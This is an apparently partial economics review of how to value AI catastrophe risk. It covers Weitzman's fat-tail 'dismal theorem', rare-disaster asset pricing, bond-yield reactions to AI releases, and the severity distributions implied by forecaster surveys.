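| 0.1% | 50% | 74% | 93% |
| None | 50% | 100% | 100% |

With γ = 2, the tail is thin enough that the floor hardly matters. With γ = 4, lowering the floor from 26 to 1 percent makes the disaster as bad as losing 85 percent of consumption, rather than half. Outcomes with a combined probability of less than 7 percent account for this change.

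Weitzman's own measure, the value of one more guaranteed unit, is even more sensitive to the floor. With γ = 3, it rises from 9.5 to 298 when the floor falls from 26 to 1 percent.

### Are the conditions too narrow?

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and doesn't apply to many kinds of uncertainty. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, uses a distribution like the one above to show that a fat tail produces the theorem's result only if the tail is very fat or risk aversion is very high. He adds that tails estimated from past economic disasters don't seem fat enough to produce it at ordinary levels of risk aversion.

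Nordhaus also notes that Weitzman's fat tail is in the logarithm of consumption, which is a much stronger assumption than a fat tail in consumption itself. In the example with β = 2, each further tenfold fall in consumption is 100 times less likely than the one before. But if the logarithm of consumption follows the t-distribution described earlier, with a mean of 0 and a scale of 1, there is roughly a 1 in 20 billion chance that consumption falls to a trillionth of today's level. With γ = 2, an extra unit of consumption at that level is worth 10^24 times as much as it is today, even though nobody could be alive to receive it, so this tiny chance dominates the average.

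A limit on the uncertain quantity would also remove the infinite result. Nordhaus uses 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide can't warm the planet by more than about 12°C. He adds that scientists rely on physics and expert judgment as well as samples of past data, so Weitzman's statistical model describes their knowledge poorly. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, notes that another standard method for choosing a prior to represent ignorance leads to thin tails, and sees no good reason to prefer Weitzman's.

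Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replies that the relevant tail is that of total welfare losses, which depends on how much damage each degree does as well as on temperature. Limiting temperature therefore doesn't by itself limit harm. Economists usually extrapolate damage estimates from small amounts of warming to very large ones. In Nordhaus's climate model, the best-known one, this gives a loss of only 19 percent of output at 10°C of warming.

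Weitzman also answers the complaint that an infinite result must be a mistake. "Infinity is a side show," he wrote in 2011, because the real problem is that the answer depends on details nobody can check. A modeller can easily remove the infinity by adding a floor or cutting off the tail, but the resulting finite number depends on where the floor or cutoff is. The table above supports him for γ of 3 or more, but not for γ = 2.

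Another of Weitzman's replies is less convincing. He imagines a policymaker who thinks a fat-tailed model and a thin-tailed one are equally likely to be right, and argues that policy should lean toward the fat-tailed model because wrongly dismissing it would do far more harm. That makes sense if the possible loss is finite, as with insuring a house against fire. If the loss is infinite, the same reasoning would favor the fat-tailed model even if the policymaker gave it only a one in a million chance of being right. The argument therefore needs the kind of limit on losses that Weitzman regards as arbitrary.

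### What if policy can't remove the tail?

Nordhaus notes that the theorem contains no policy choice. If no defense could stop the very largest asteroids, their harm would not affect how much to spend on stopping smaller ones. Similarly, if some AI catastrophes would happen whatever a government did, they would not affect its choice between safety measures.

Other critics, whom Millner discusses, point out that people need not give up everything just because the first guaranteed unit has infinite value. Once they have set aside a reserve that is certain to survive, the next unit is worth much less. In the example with β = 2 and γ = 3, a guaranteed reserve worth 10 percent of today's consumption would reduce the expected loss from infinite to the equivalent of a certain 42 percent fall in consumption.

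Millner accepts the mathematics but doubts that anyone can guarantee such a reserve against climate change. He shows that if policy can only make extreme warming less likely, the result can again be infinite. Under common assumptions about climate and damages, γ needs only to be above 1.5 for this to happen. The same doubt applies to an AI disaster. Stored food would help people through a long power failure, but a hostile AI could destroy or seize it.

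According to Weitzman, Nordhaus also relies on people learning how serious the danger is and changing course. Weitzman replies that carbon dioxide stays in the air too long for this to be safe. He cites a study in which about 70 percent of the excess would remain a century after all emissions stopped. People can switch off software much faster than carbon dioxide leaves the air, but only while they still control the software.

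### Should any loss be infinitely bad?

The strangest part of Weitzman's model may be its utility function, which makes zero consumption infinitely bad unless there is a floor. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Under the model, they should pay even if the chance of a strike is 1 in 10^20 or far smaller. Real societies don't behave like this, and it is hard to see why they should.

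Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepts that there are good reasons to expect fat tails in climate outcomes but argues that it makes little sense for the value of an extra unit of consumption to be unlimited. If that value has a limit, expected marginal utility is finite, and a thin-tailed risk can even justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

Two invented disasters show how this could happen. The first has a 1 percent chance of destroying 99 percent of consumption, and the second has a 10 percent chance of destroying 70 percent. With γ = 2 and no floor, the first is about four times as bad as the second. With a floor at 12.5 percent, the second is more than three times as bad as the first, because losses beyond the floor add no further harm. A planner who left out the floor would put most of the money into preventing the rarer disaster.

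Millner finds this kind of criticism the most convincing of all. He suggests another utility function:

u(C) = ζ(ν + C/γ)^(1−γ)

The constant ν is positive, and ζ is negative when γ is above 1. For rich people, this utility function behaves almost exactly like CRRA utility, but it stays finite at zero consumption, so it needs no separate floor. Changing ν from 0.001 to 1 changes the value of a guaranteed unit by a factor of about 100 million, although the exact choice matters little once ν is above 1. Choosing ν still means deciding how bad the worst outcome is.

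Looking at how much individuals would pay doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Millner shows that even if everyone's utility is finite at zero consumption, the total across people can be infinite if a few are extremely averse to risk. This result depends on the population including people with unlimited risk aversion, so it may reflect the way utilities are added up more than the nature of catastrophes.

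He also argues that a model with consumption near zero has to include deaths. Suppose that population falls in proportion to C^θ as consumption approaches zero. Adding up everyone's welfare then gives a finite result if

θ > γ − 1

With γ = 3, a population that followed this rule would lose more than 99 percent of its people if consumption fell by 90 percent. Millner thinks an actual population would fall even faster as consumption approached zero.

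However, this calculation assigns the dead a welfare of zero, so deaths among people close to starvation raise total welfare. Martin and Pindyck designed their method to avoid this flaw.

### What carries over to AI

Weitzman worries less about dangers with long records or strong theoretical limits. Astronomers know a lot about asteroids, for example, so he considers a large strike far less likely than a climate disaster. By this standard, AI looks more like climate change than asteroids, because there is no record of advanced AI systems causing disasters and no accepted limit on the damage they could do. But the dismal theorem may not apply to every kind of AI catastrophe.

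The fat-tail problem doesn't apply to deaths if each death is a finite loss. The share of people killed, ψ, can't exceed 1, so the expected share can't either. In Jones's model, extinction is the worst possible outcome, and the term for δ caps the loss. Uncertainty about δ doesn't change this, because only the average of δ matters to the planner.

Even so, a fat tail in deaths can greatly change the average. Suppose an AI disaster kills at least 0.1 percent of people, and the chance that it kills more than a share ψ is (0.001/ψ)^a. Any draw above 100 percent counts as extinction. With a = 2, the average share killed is 0.2 percent, and almost none of it comes from extinction. With a = 0.5, the average is 6.2 percent, and extinction accounts for about half. A thirtyfold difference could easily change the decision whether to adopt AI, but the planner needs only the average and doesn't have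 to assume a floor.

The results differ when the fat tail is in consumption losses. Suppose an AI disaster kills nobody but leaves people with a random share z of today's consumption, drawn from the distribution with β = 2, and permanently lowers growth from 10 to 2 percent. The table shows the highest probability of this disaster that Jones's planner would accept if it were the only risk.

| How the planner treats the worst losses | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 4 |
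|---|---|---|---|
| Floor at 26% of today's consumption | 47% | 21% | 8% |
| Floor at 1% | 40% | 7% | 0.25% |
| Floor at 0.1% | 40% | 5% | 0.025% |
| No floor | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| No floor, but nothing is worse than extinction | 42% | 17% | 7% |

With γ = 4, lowering the floor from 26 to 1 percent makes the planner about 30 times as strict. At the lower floor, the disaster counts as nearly four times as bad as extinction, even though everyone survives. Few people would accept that. If the planner refuses to count any outcome as worse than extinction, the tolerated probability is 7 percent (last row), and the planner no longer has to choose a floor.

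If z were instead the share of people who survived, and survivors kept their consumption and 10 percent growth, the planner would accept a 15 percent chance of disaster with γ = 2, 6 percent with γ = 3 and 3 percent with γ = 4. The distribution of deaths affects these figures only through its average, a third of the population. With γ = 2, the planner accepts a much lower chance of disaster when it kills people than when it reduces consumption. With γ = 4, which kind of disaster the planner tolerates less depends on how the worst consumption losses are treated.

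The cap on losses rules out futures in which people survive but would be better off dead. If a powerful AI could keep people alive in terrible conditions, extinction wouldn't be the worst outcome, and the planner would again have to decide how bad a life can be. This possibility is a stronger reason to worry about the tail than an ordinary economic collapse, in which people whose consumption fell close to zero would soon die.

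Fat tails can also make AI look better. In Weitzman's model, uncertainty about σ makes both collapse and enormous growth more likely. The chance of enormous growth hardly matters when γ is above 1, but when γ is below 1 it makes expected utility infinitely good, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction, as with Jones's singularity. The estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) that Lashkari cites imply a γ below 1. A planner who rejects this conclusion because it depends on impossibly rich futures should be equally suspicious of a refusal that depends on people living on a trillionth of today's consumption.

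## Can past economic disasters be used to price AI catastrophe?

Nobody has measured the risk of extreme losses from AI, but economists have measured it for wars, revolutions and depressions. They use national accounts to work out how often economies have collapsed, and the returns on shares and government bills to work out how much people dislike the risk. They then combine the two to estimate what people would pay to avoid such disasters.

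### Why the risk of a crash makes shares pay well

Barro and Ursúa (2011) report in *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters* that shares have returned 8.4 percent a year after inflation since about 1870, averaged across countries, and short-term government bills 1.3 percent. Part of the gap arises because companies borrow, which makes their shares riskier. The remaining 5 points or so, called the equity premium, puzzled economists because consumption normally varies too little from year to year to explain why investors would demand so much extra return for holding shares.

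In 1988, the economist Thomas Rietz suggested that investors fear rare crashes. Shares would lose value in a crash, when people most needed the money, so investors hold them only if they pay well on average. Investors accept a low return on government bills because bills would keep their value. Critics wanted evidence that such crashes were common enough to explain these returns, and in 2006 Robert Barro supplied it with 60 falls in GDP per person of at least 15 percent across 35 countries.

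In the simplest model, a disaster has a yearly probability q and permanently destroys a share φ of both consumption and the value of shares. The premium is then

γσ² + q × E[φ × ((1 − φ)^(−γ) − 1)]

where σ is the ordinary variation in consumption growth. In rich countries since the Second World War, σ has been about 3 percent, so with γ = 3.5 the first term is only 0.3 points. In the second term, φ is what a shareholder loses, and the inner bracket is how much more a dollar is worth after the disaster than before. A dollar is worth 2.4 times as much after a 22 percent fall in consumption and 25 times as much after a 60 percent fall. A 60 percent disaster therefore adds 47 times as much to the premium as an equally likely 22 percent one.

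### What the records contain

Barro and Ursúa (2008), in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, improved the GDP data and added consumption, which matters more for the theory. During both world wars, for example, British consumption fell by about 17 percent while GDP rose. Barro and Ursúa count a crisis whenever consumption or GDP per person falls by at least 10 percent from peak to trough.

| | Consumption | GDP |
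|---|---|---|
| Countries | 24 | 36 |
| Crises | 95 | 152 |
| Yearly chance that a crisis begins | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Average fall | 22% | 21% |
| Average length | 3.6 years | 3.5 years |

If Barro and Ursúa count only falls of 15 percent or more, the yearly chance of a disaster drops to about 2 percent. The model matches the equity premium with γ = 3.5. It also matches the low return on bills, but only because they choose the discount rate to fit that return.

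Most of the premium comes from a few very severe episodes. If every crisis cut consumption by the same 22 percent, disasters would add only 1.1 points to the premium. But Russian consumption fell by 71 percent during the First World War and the revolution, and Japanese consumption had fallen by 64 percent by 1945. Countries at war lost 32 percent of consumption on average, compared with 15 percent in other crises. When Barro and Ursúa leave out wars, they can no longer explain the premium with a reasonable γ.

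Barro and Tao Jin (2011) fitted a curve to the sizes of these crises. In its upper tail, the chance that less than a share z of consumption survives is proportional to z^α. They estimate α at 4.2 for consumption and 3.5 for GDP, so halving z makes a disaster about 18 times rarer with the consumption data and 11 times rarer with GDP. Because the curve allows for disasters worse than any on record, a lower γ is enough to explain the premium, 3.0 with the consumption data and 2.8 with GDP. The premium is finite only if γ is below α, which is a milder form of the problem Weitzman raised.

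Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues (2013), in *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, drop the assumption that losses are permanent. Using data from 24 countries over more than a century, they find that countries regain about half of the lost consumption. In the working-paper version, they estimate that consumption falls for an average of six years, by about 30 percent in total. Partial recovery makes disasters less threatening to shareholders, so this model explains a substantially smaller equity premium than simpler models do.

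Other economists infer the risk of disasters from market prices. As Martin and Pindyck explain, Robert Pindyck and Neng Wang (2013) solve for the frequency and size of shocks that would fit economic and financial data, rather than counting past disasters. David Backus, Mikhail Chernov and Ian Martin (2011) use the prices of stock options, some of which pay out when the market falls. Both approaches imply smaller, more frequent shocks than the historical record does.

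### Different disasters, same returns

This disagreement is hard to settle from returns alone, because very different disasters can produce the same returns. The next table illustrates this with γ = 3.5. Within each row, all disasters are permanent and the same size, and consumption otherwise grows by 2.5 percent a year. Every row gives an equity premium of 5 percentage points and a 1 percent return on bills, but each needs a different discount rate. The last column gives willingness to pay (WTP) to remove the disasters, as a permanent share of consumption.

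| Consumption lost (φ) | How often it must happen | WTP |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Every 6 years | 35% |
| 40% | Every 40 years | 30% |
| 60% | Every 280 years | 22% |

The frequencies differ by a factor of almost 50, but willingness to pay (WTP) differs by less than a factor of two. Economists can therefore use returns to estimate roughly how much people would pay to avoid disasters, but not how likely or how large the disasters are. They can get the frequencies and sizes of wars and depressions from national accounts, but they have no such record for AI.

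### Borrowing the numbers for AI

To treat an AI disaster the same way, a modeller has to choose how often it happens, how much consumption it destroys, how much of that consumption is later recovered, and γ.

γ seems at first to transfer most easily, because it describes people's preferences rather than disasters. It also strongly affects how much extinction risk Jones's planner accepts. With 10 percent growth, the cutoff is 4.9 percent when γ = 2, 2.2 percent when γ = 2.8, and 1.3 percent when γ = 3.5. A planner with a γ estimated from the stock market would therefore accept much less extinction risk than one with γ = 2, even before counting smaller catastrophes.

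However, Barro and Ursúa's model separates people's dislike of risk from their dislike of uneven consumption over time, and the value of 3.5 applies only to the dislike of risk. Barro and Ursúa say that a value below 1 for the other parameter gives more sensible share prices. Jones uses one γ for both, so putting 3.5 into Jones's model also assumes that people gain very little from becoming richer, which the stock market evidence doesn't show.

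The size of the disaster and the growth rate afterwards also matter. The next table shows the share of welfare that Jones's planner loses if AI arrives and immediately causes a disaster, with γ = 3.5.

| Fall in consumption | Growth continues at 10% | Growth drops to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 22%, permanent | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| 60%, permanent | 4.1% | 17% |
| 60%, half regained at once | 0.7% | 3.9% |

A 10 percent chance of a permanent 60 percent fall followed by slow growth amounts to an expected loss of 1.7 percent, which is above the cutoff of 1.3 percent, so the planner rejects AI even if extinction is impossible. If growth continues at 10 percent, the expected loss is 0.4 percent, and the planner can still accept an extinction risk of about 0.9 percent. History is a poor guide to which growth rate is right, because no recorded disaster came from a technology that was also making the economy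 grow five times as fast.

The arrival rate is the hardest number to justify. The 3.6 percent figure is the chance that a single country enters a crisis in a given year. Crises also cluster in time. In rich countries, the standard deviation of yearly consumption growth fell from 8.7 percent in 1914 to 1947 to 2.6 percent afterwards. The closest precedents for a worldwide AI disaster would be the two world wars and the Great Depression, none of which AI caused. Three events between 1870 and 2006 are consistent with any yearly rate from about 0.5 to 6 percent.

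The records also leave out some of the worst cases. Malaysia and Singapore have no figures for the Second World War, and Barro and Ursúa exclude both countries because using only the years with data would make disasters look too rare. Later work added Russia, China and Turkey, which reduces the bias. But nobody would be left to record an extinction, so even complete records would contain only disasters with survivors.

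Consumption per person also leaves out the harm from deaths. Martin and Pindyck think that deaths in the great wars probably did more harm than the lost consumption. A modeller who took the consumption loss φ from those wars and set the death term ψ to zero would probably miss more than half of the harm.

### Why markets can price a collapse but hardly extinction

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term interest rates can show whether investors expect advanced AI. People have less reason to save if they expect to become much richer or to die before they can spend the money, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. With log utility and a discount rate of 1 percent, the interest rate after inflation is 2 percent if consumption grows 1 percent a year and 31 percent if it grows 30 percent.

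In January 2023, Chow and colleagues concluded from low 30- to 50-year interest rates that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. The Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) still raised the question of why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates.

A catastrophe with survivors complicates this argument, because the fear of becoming poor makes people save more. Ignoring ordinary fluctuations, the safe interest rate is

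ρ + δ + γg − q × E[(1 − φ)^(−γ) − 1]

where ρ is the discount rate, g is normal growth, and δ and q are yearly probabilities. Extinction risk raises the rate, while the risk of a collapse lowers it. The table shows the effect of a 1 percent yearly chance of each event when γ = 2. It extends the formula to deaths by assuming that investors get nothing from money that arrives after they die.

| Event | Change in the safe interest rate |
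|---|---|
| Everyone dies | +1.0 points |
| 20% die and survivors lose nothing | +0.2 points |
| Nobody dies and consumption falls 40% | −1.8 points |
| 20% die and survivors' consumption falls 40% | −1.2 points |

Investors value a bond that still pays after an economic collapse because each dollar matters more then. After a 40 percent fall in consumption, a dollar matters 2.8 times as much. Nobody can collect after extinction, so no contract can insure against it and there is no insurance price to observe. Extinction risk makes every future payment less valuable, as impatience does, and an economist can't separate the two by looking at the interest rate.

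Deaths can likewise make a disaster harder to detect from interest rates. A 40 percent fall in consumption changes the interest rate less if many people also die, even though the disaster is worse. If survivors' consumption doesn't fall at all, only the expected share of people killed affects the rate, as in the expected-loss rule.

Low interest rates are therefore weak evidence that investors see no danger in AI. A 1 percent yearly chance of extinction and a 0.56 percent yearly chance of a 40 percent collapse would cancel out, leaving the rate unchanged. Chow and colleagues accept that greater uncertainty can lower the rate. They also note that growth might not raise the rate if new products keep extra spending valuable, or if people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's.

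High interest rates wouldn't be strong evidence that people expect a catastrophe either. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world where people who are richer when AI arrives will control more of its labor. Competition for wealth could then push one-year interest rates to 10 to 16 percent even if there were no risk of catastrophe.

### What bond yields did when new models came out

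*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 major AI releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell after the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors had taken the releases as signs of faster growth or a higher risk of extinction.

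Yields fell mainly around 17 releases when users of the forecasting site Metaculus brought forward their predicted date for general AI. Yields didn't change significantly around the other 13. With so few releases, leaving out two or three particular dates can make the result statistically insignificant, though yields still fall.

Andrews and Farboodi also test whether a change in extinction risk alone could explain the result. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability should move both prices by the same proportion. But the ratio between the two prices changed at longer maturities. So investors must also have changed their expectations about futures in which people survive.

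In the simplest model, with γ = 2, the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome is either extinction or such abundance that extra money is worthless. It would be odd for news of faster AI progress to make investors expect less growth or consider an extreme outcome less likely.

A greater fear of partial disaster would more naturally explain why yields fell. By the formula above, they would fall by the same amount if each release raised the yearly chance of a permanent 40 percent loss of consumption by about 0.055 percentage points. But over 30 releases, that yearly chance would rise by about 1.6 points, which seems too large for this to be the whole explanation.

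Andrews and Farboodi discuss several alternative explanations. AI could shift income from people who buy bonds to people who own shares. Rich investors might save much of what they gain from AI, increasing demand for bonds. Faster growth could also make US government debt safer, although the price of insuring that debt showed no clear pattern around the releases. They conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

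### AI shares as insurance

*Hedging the Singularity* models a disaster that would appear as a boom in national accounts. Total consumption jumps by 50 percent, but the typical household's share halves, so the household consumes 25 percent less. With a risk aversion of γ = 4, an extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to that household as before. Dividends from AI companies more than triple, but households can't fully insure themselves by buying AI shares, because much of the gain goes to private companies and to companies that don't exist yet.

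If this disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and never causes extinction, AI shares sell for 26.5 times their dividends and other shares for 13.3 times. If one in five such disasters kills everyone, the ratios fall to 20.5 and 12.0, so the gap between them narrows even though the danger is greater.

Running the model in reverse gives a rough estimate of the chance of disaster from share prices. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen roughly 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, which the paper suggests is broadly consistent with a yearly chance of disaster of 0.5 to 1 percent. But the paper also notes that some of the difference comes from higher earnings, and that the Nasdaq includes many companies other than AI firms.

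The prices are also very sensitive to the size of the disaster. If output rises tenfold but the household's share falls to a twentieth of what it was, the household's consumption halves. The model then gives AI shares an infinite price, even if the yearly chance of such a disaster is only 0.5 percent.

Another part of the paper models when households would block AI. It assigns extinction a utility of zero and everyone alive a negative utility, so extinction counts as better than survival. Martin and Pindyck's method avoids this flaw. The paper's author, Andrew Chen, is an economist at the Federal Reserve Board who had AI agents write most of it. He says in the preface that the main result about blocking AI is correct only if the model leaves out extinction.

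Uncertainty about the size of an economic boom can also raise the equity premium. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) replaces rare disasters with rare jumps in productivity. Five large US technology companies expect to invest about $755 billion in 2026, up from $226 billion in 2024. Wachter and Wachter calculate that spending on this scale makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold, and they allow for possible further jumps. With γ = 3, the safe interest rate rises by about half a point and the equity premium by about 3 points. An economist who applied the disaster formula to that rise would conclude that investors feared a collapse, when they might only be unsure how large the boom would be.

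## What severity distribution do forecasts imply?

No AI catastrophes have happened yet, so a modeller who wants a severity distribution has to ask people for their guesses. Most surveys cover only one outcome, but a few cover two or more levels of severity, which is enough to estimate roughly how many deaths respondents expect.

The best known is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events a year or two ahead. They argued in teams and won prizes for persuasive reasoning. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views. Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives the median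 forecasts for AI:

| By 2100 | 88 superforecasters | About 30 AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 0.38% | 3% |

### From two answers to an expected loss

Forecasts of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of people include extinction, so the modeller has to subtract the probability of extinction to get the probability of a catastrophe that leaves survivors. The result is 1.75 percent for superforecasters and 9 percent for experts. These differences are estimates of q, and the extinction forecasts are estimates of δ.

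The expected-loss rule also needs the average share of people killed in catastrophes with survivors, which forecasters were not asked to estimate. It must lie between 10 and 100 percent. At 10 percent, the expected loss is 0.56 percent for superforecasters (0.38 + 0.1 × 1.75) and 3.9 percent for experts. If these catastrophes kill almost everyone, the expected loss is about 2.13 percent for superforecasters and 12 percent for experts. All four figures leave out disasters that kill less than a tenth of the population.

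Jones's cutoffs for 10 percent growth are 4.9 percent with γ = 2 and 1.9 percent with γ = 3. A planner who believes the superforecasters adopts AI with γ = 2, and also with γ = 3 unless the catastrophes with survivors kill more than 87 percent of people on average. A planner who believes the experts rejects AI with γ = 3 because the extinction risk alone exceeds the cutoff. With γ = 2, this planner adopts AI unless the catastrophes with survivors kill more than 21 percent of people on average.

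### Two curves that fit the same forecasts

Two thresholds can't show whether the average is above or below 21 percent, because very different curves pass through both points.

Extinction could be the far end of a single smooth curve of severities. Suppose the chance of killing more than a given share of people falls by the same factor each time that share doubles. A factor of about 1.5 fits the experts' two answers. Catastrophes with survivors would then kill 30 percent of humanity on average, and about 17 percent of them would kill more than half.

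Alternatively, extinction could have its own causes, such as a hostile superintelligence, while other AI disasters could resemble severe pandemics and rarely kill much more than a tenth of people. If the chance of a disaster with survivors falls eightfold with each doubling of the death toll, fewer than 1 percent of such disasters kill more than half of humanity, and the average one kills 15 percent.

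| Assumption about catastrophes with survivors | Expected loss, superforecasters | Expected loss, experts |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.38% | 3.0% |
| Each kills barely 10% | 0.56% | 3.9% |
| Steep curve, with extinction separate | 0.64% | 4.3% |
| Smooth curve up to extinction | 0.88% | 5.7% |
| Each kills almost everyone | 2.13% | 12% |

With γ = 2 and the experts' forecasts, the planner adopts AI under the steep curve and rejects it under the smooth one. More precise estimates of the two original probabilities wouldn't settle which curve is right.

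The same problem affects comparisons between AI and other dangers. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4 percent chance of killing more than a tenth of people by 2100, but only a 0.074 percent chance of causing extinction. They put the extinction risk from AI about five times as high. Nuclear weapons would still cause more expected deaths if catastrophes with survivors kill more than 14 percent of people on average, assuming the average is the same for both.

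### When the deaths happen, and in which world

Jones's cutoff applies to a risk people face on the day they adopt AI, but the tournament's forecasts cover risks through 2100. Experts put only 1.1 percentage points of their 3 percent extinction risk before 2050, and later deaths reduce welfare less.

The next table allows for this, using the experts' forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 and Jones's effective discount rate of 2 percent. It counts years from 2022, places each period's risk at the middle of the period, and assumes that catastrophes with survivors kill 30 percent of people on average.

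| Case | Cutoff | Expected loss, extinction only | Expected loss, all catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 2, all risk at adoption | 4.9% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| γ = 2, risk spread to 2100 | 4.9% | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| γ = 3, all risk at adoption | 1.9% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| γ = 3, risk spread to 2100 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

The smaller catastrophes change the decision in the first and last rows. Once the planner allows for timing, they no longer change it with γ = 2 but start to with γ = 3. In the last row, even an average death toll of 10 percent brings the expected loss up to about the cutoff.

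The share of AI catastrophes expected to cause extinction also rises with the length of the forecast period. Experts put it at about 6 percent for the period to 2030 and 25 percent for the period to 2100. Superforecasters put it at 1 percent and 18 percent. A severity distribution for the next few years should therefore put less weight on extinction than one for the whole century.

A planner deciding whether to adopt advanced AI also needs to know the risk if it arrives, but the tournament's main forecasts include futures where it never does. A follow-up questionnaire asked how likely extinction by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can fully replace human labor, arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent and the experts' from 2 percent to 6 percent.

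If the risk of smaller catastrophes, those with survivors, rose in the same proportion, superforecasters would give them a probability of about 4.6 percent. With all the risk at adoption and γ = 3, a planner who counted only extinction would then adopt AI, but one who also counted the smaller catastrophes would reject it if they killed more than about 20 percent of people on average.

### Other forecasts with more than one level

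The two-threshold method is older than the tournament. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) summarizes an informal survey of participants at a conference in Oxford in July 2008. Their median estimate of the chance that superintelligent AI would kill at least a million people by 2100 was 10 percent. The median was 5 percent both for at least a billion deaths and for extinction.

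Taken literally, these answers imply no chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a billion people but not everyone. A billion was about 15 percent of the world's population at the time, so the expected loss is between 5.0 and 5.8 percent of the population, and an extinction-only model captures nearly all of it. The same respondents gave a very different pattern for nuclear war, with medians of 30, 10 and 1 percent. But Sandberg and Bostrom warn readers to take the results "with a grain of salt", and equal medians don't mean that each respondent gave the same probability for a billion deaths as for extinction.

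Metaculus users answer a chain of conditional questions. In late 2024, their forecasts gave a 30 percent chance that, at some point before 2100, the world's population would fall by at least 10 percent within five years, and a 37 percent chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. Multiplying the two gives an 11 percent chance of an AI catastrophe. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), 309 forecasters put the chance that such a catastrophe would reduce the population by 95 percent or more at 30 percent. Together, these forecasts imply an expected loss of between 3.9 and 10.7 percent of the world's population.

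However, Metaculus showed 65 percent for the same question around September 2024, which would put the expected loss between 7.2 and 10.9 percent. With γ = 2 and all the risk at adoption, the first range doesn't settle whether to adopt AI, while the second rules out adoption. The probability that AI would be the cause has also varied. Metaculus has also shown it at 30 percent, with a range from 10 to 67 percent.

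In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used a much higher threshold. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 people skeptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about it. The median skeptic gave a 1 percent chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of people within a five-year period before 2100, and a 0.12 percent chance of existential catastrophe. The concerned group's medians were 32 and 20 percent.

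If existential catastrophe counts as a total loss, the skeptics' expected loss is at least 0.65 percent, more than five times the 0.12 percent from existential catastrophe alone. The lower figure is below Growiec and Prettner's preferred cutoff of 0.28 percent, but 0.65 percent is well above it. The concerned group's expected loss is at least 27 percent, and at their estimates Jones's planner rejects AI with γ = 2 or 3 whether or not the smaller catastrophes count.

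The skeptics' answer also gives a rough check on the shape of the curve. A smooth curve through the tournament superforecasters' two answers puts the chance of losing more than 60 percent of people at 0.56 percent, but the skeptics said 1 percent. If superforecasters in general agreed with the skeptics, their expected loss would be between 0.87 and 1.68 percent, instead of between 0.56 and 2.13 percent. The whole range would be below 1.9 percent, so a planner with γ = 3 could adopt AI without knowing anything more about the curve. This calculation combines answers from two different groups, but it suggests how much a third threshold can help.

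### The newest figures

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the most recent forecasts, which the institute's regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters gave in May and June 2026. Experts considered a slow scenario for AI progress by 2030, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

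| Median expert's chance that AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The rapid scenario fits Jones's assumption of 10 percent growth better. The published highlights give no separate figure for extinction, so the expected loss could be anywhere from 1 to 10 percent. If all the risk came at adoption, a planner with γ = 2 would reject AI when the average catastrophe, including extinction, killed more than 49 percent of people. The smooth curves from the 2022 tournament give averages of 41 percent for superforecasters and 48 percent for experts, so the planner would only just adopt AI.

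If the 10 percent risk is spread over time, as before, it is equivalent to a risk of about 6 percent today. With γ = 2, the planner adopts AI unless the average catastrophe kills more than about 80 percent of people. With γ = 3, the limit is about 32 percent, and both smooth curves have averages above it.

The planner's choice depends on AI's benefits as much as on the death toll. If rapid AI progress raised growth only from 2 to 4 percent a year, Jones's cutoff for γ = 2 would be 2.5 percent. If all the risk came at adoption, an average death toll of 25 percent would then be enough for the planner to reject AI.

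A modeller who wanted one overall probability would also have to weight the scenarios. *Introducing LEAP*, which describes the panel's earlier results, reports that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23 percent chance and slow progress 28 percent. These weights imply an overall chance of about 4 to 8 percent that AI kills more than a tenth of people by 2100, depending on how dangerous the middle scenario is. But a commenter argues that the panel's question didn't ask for the probability of each scenario, so this range may be wrong.

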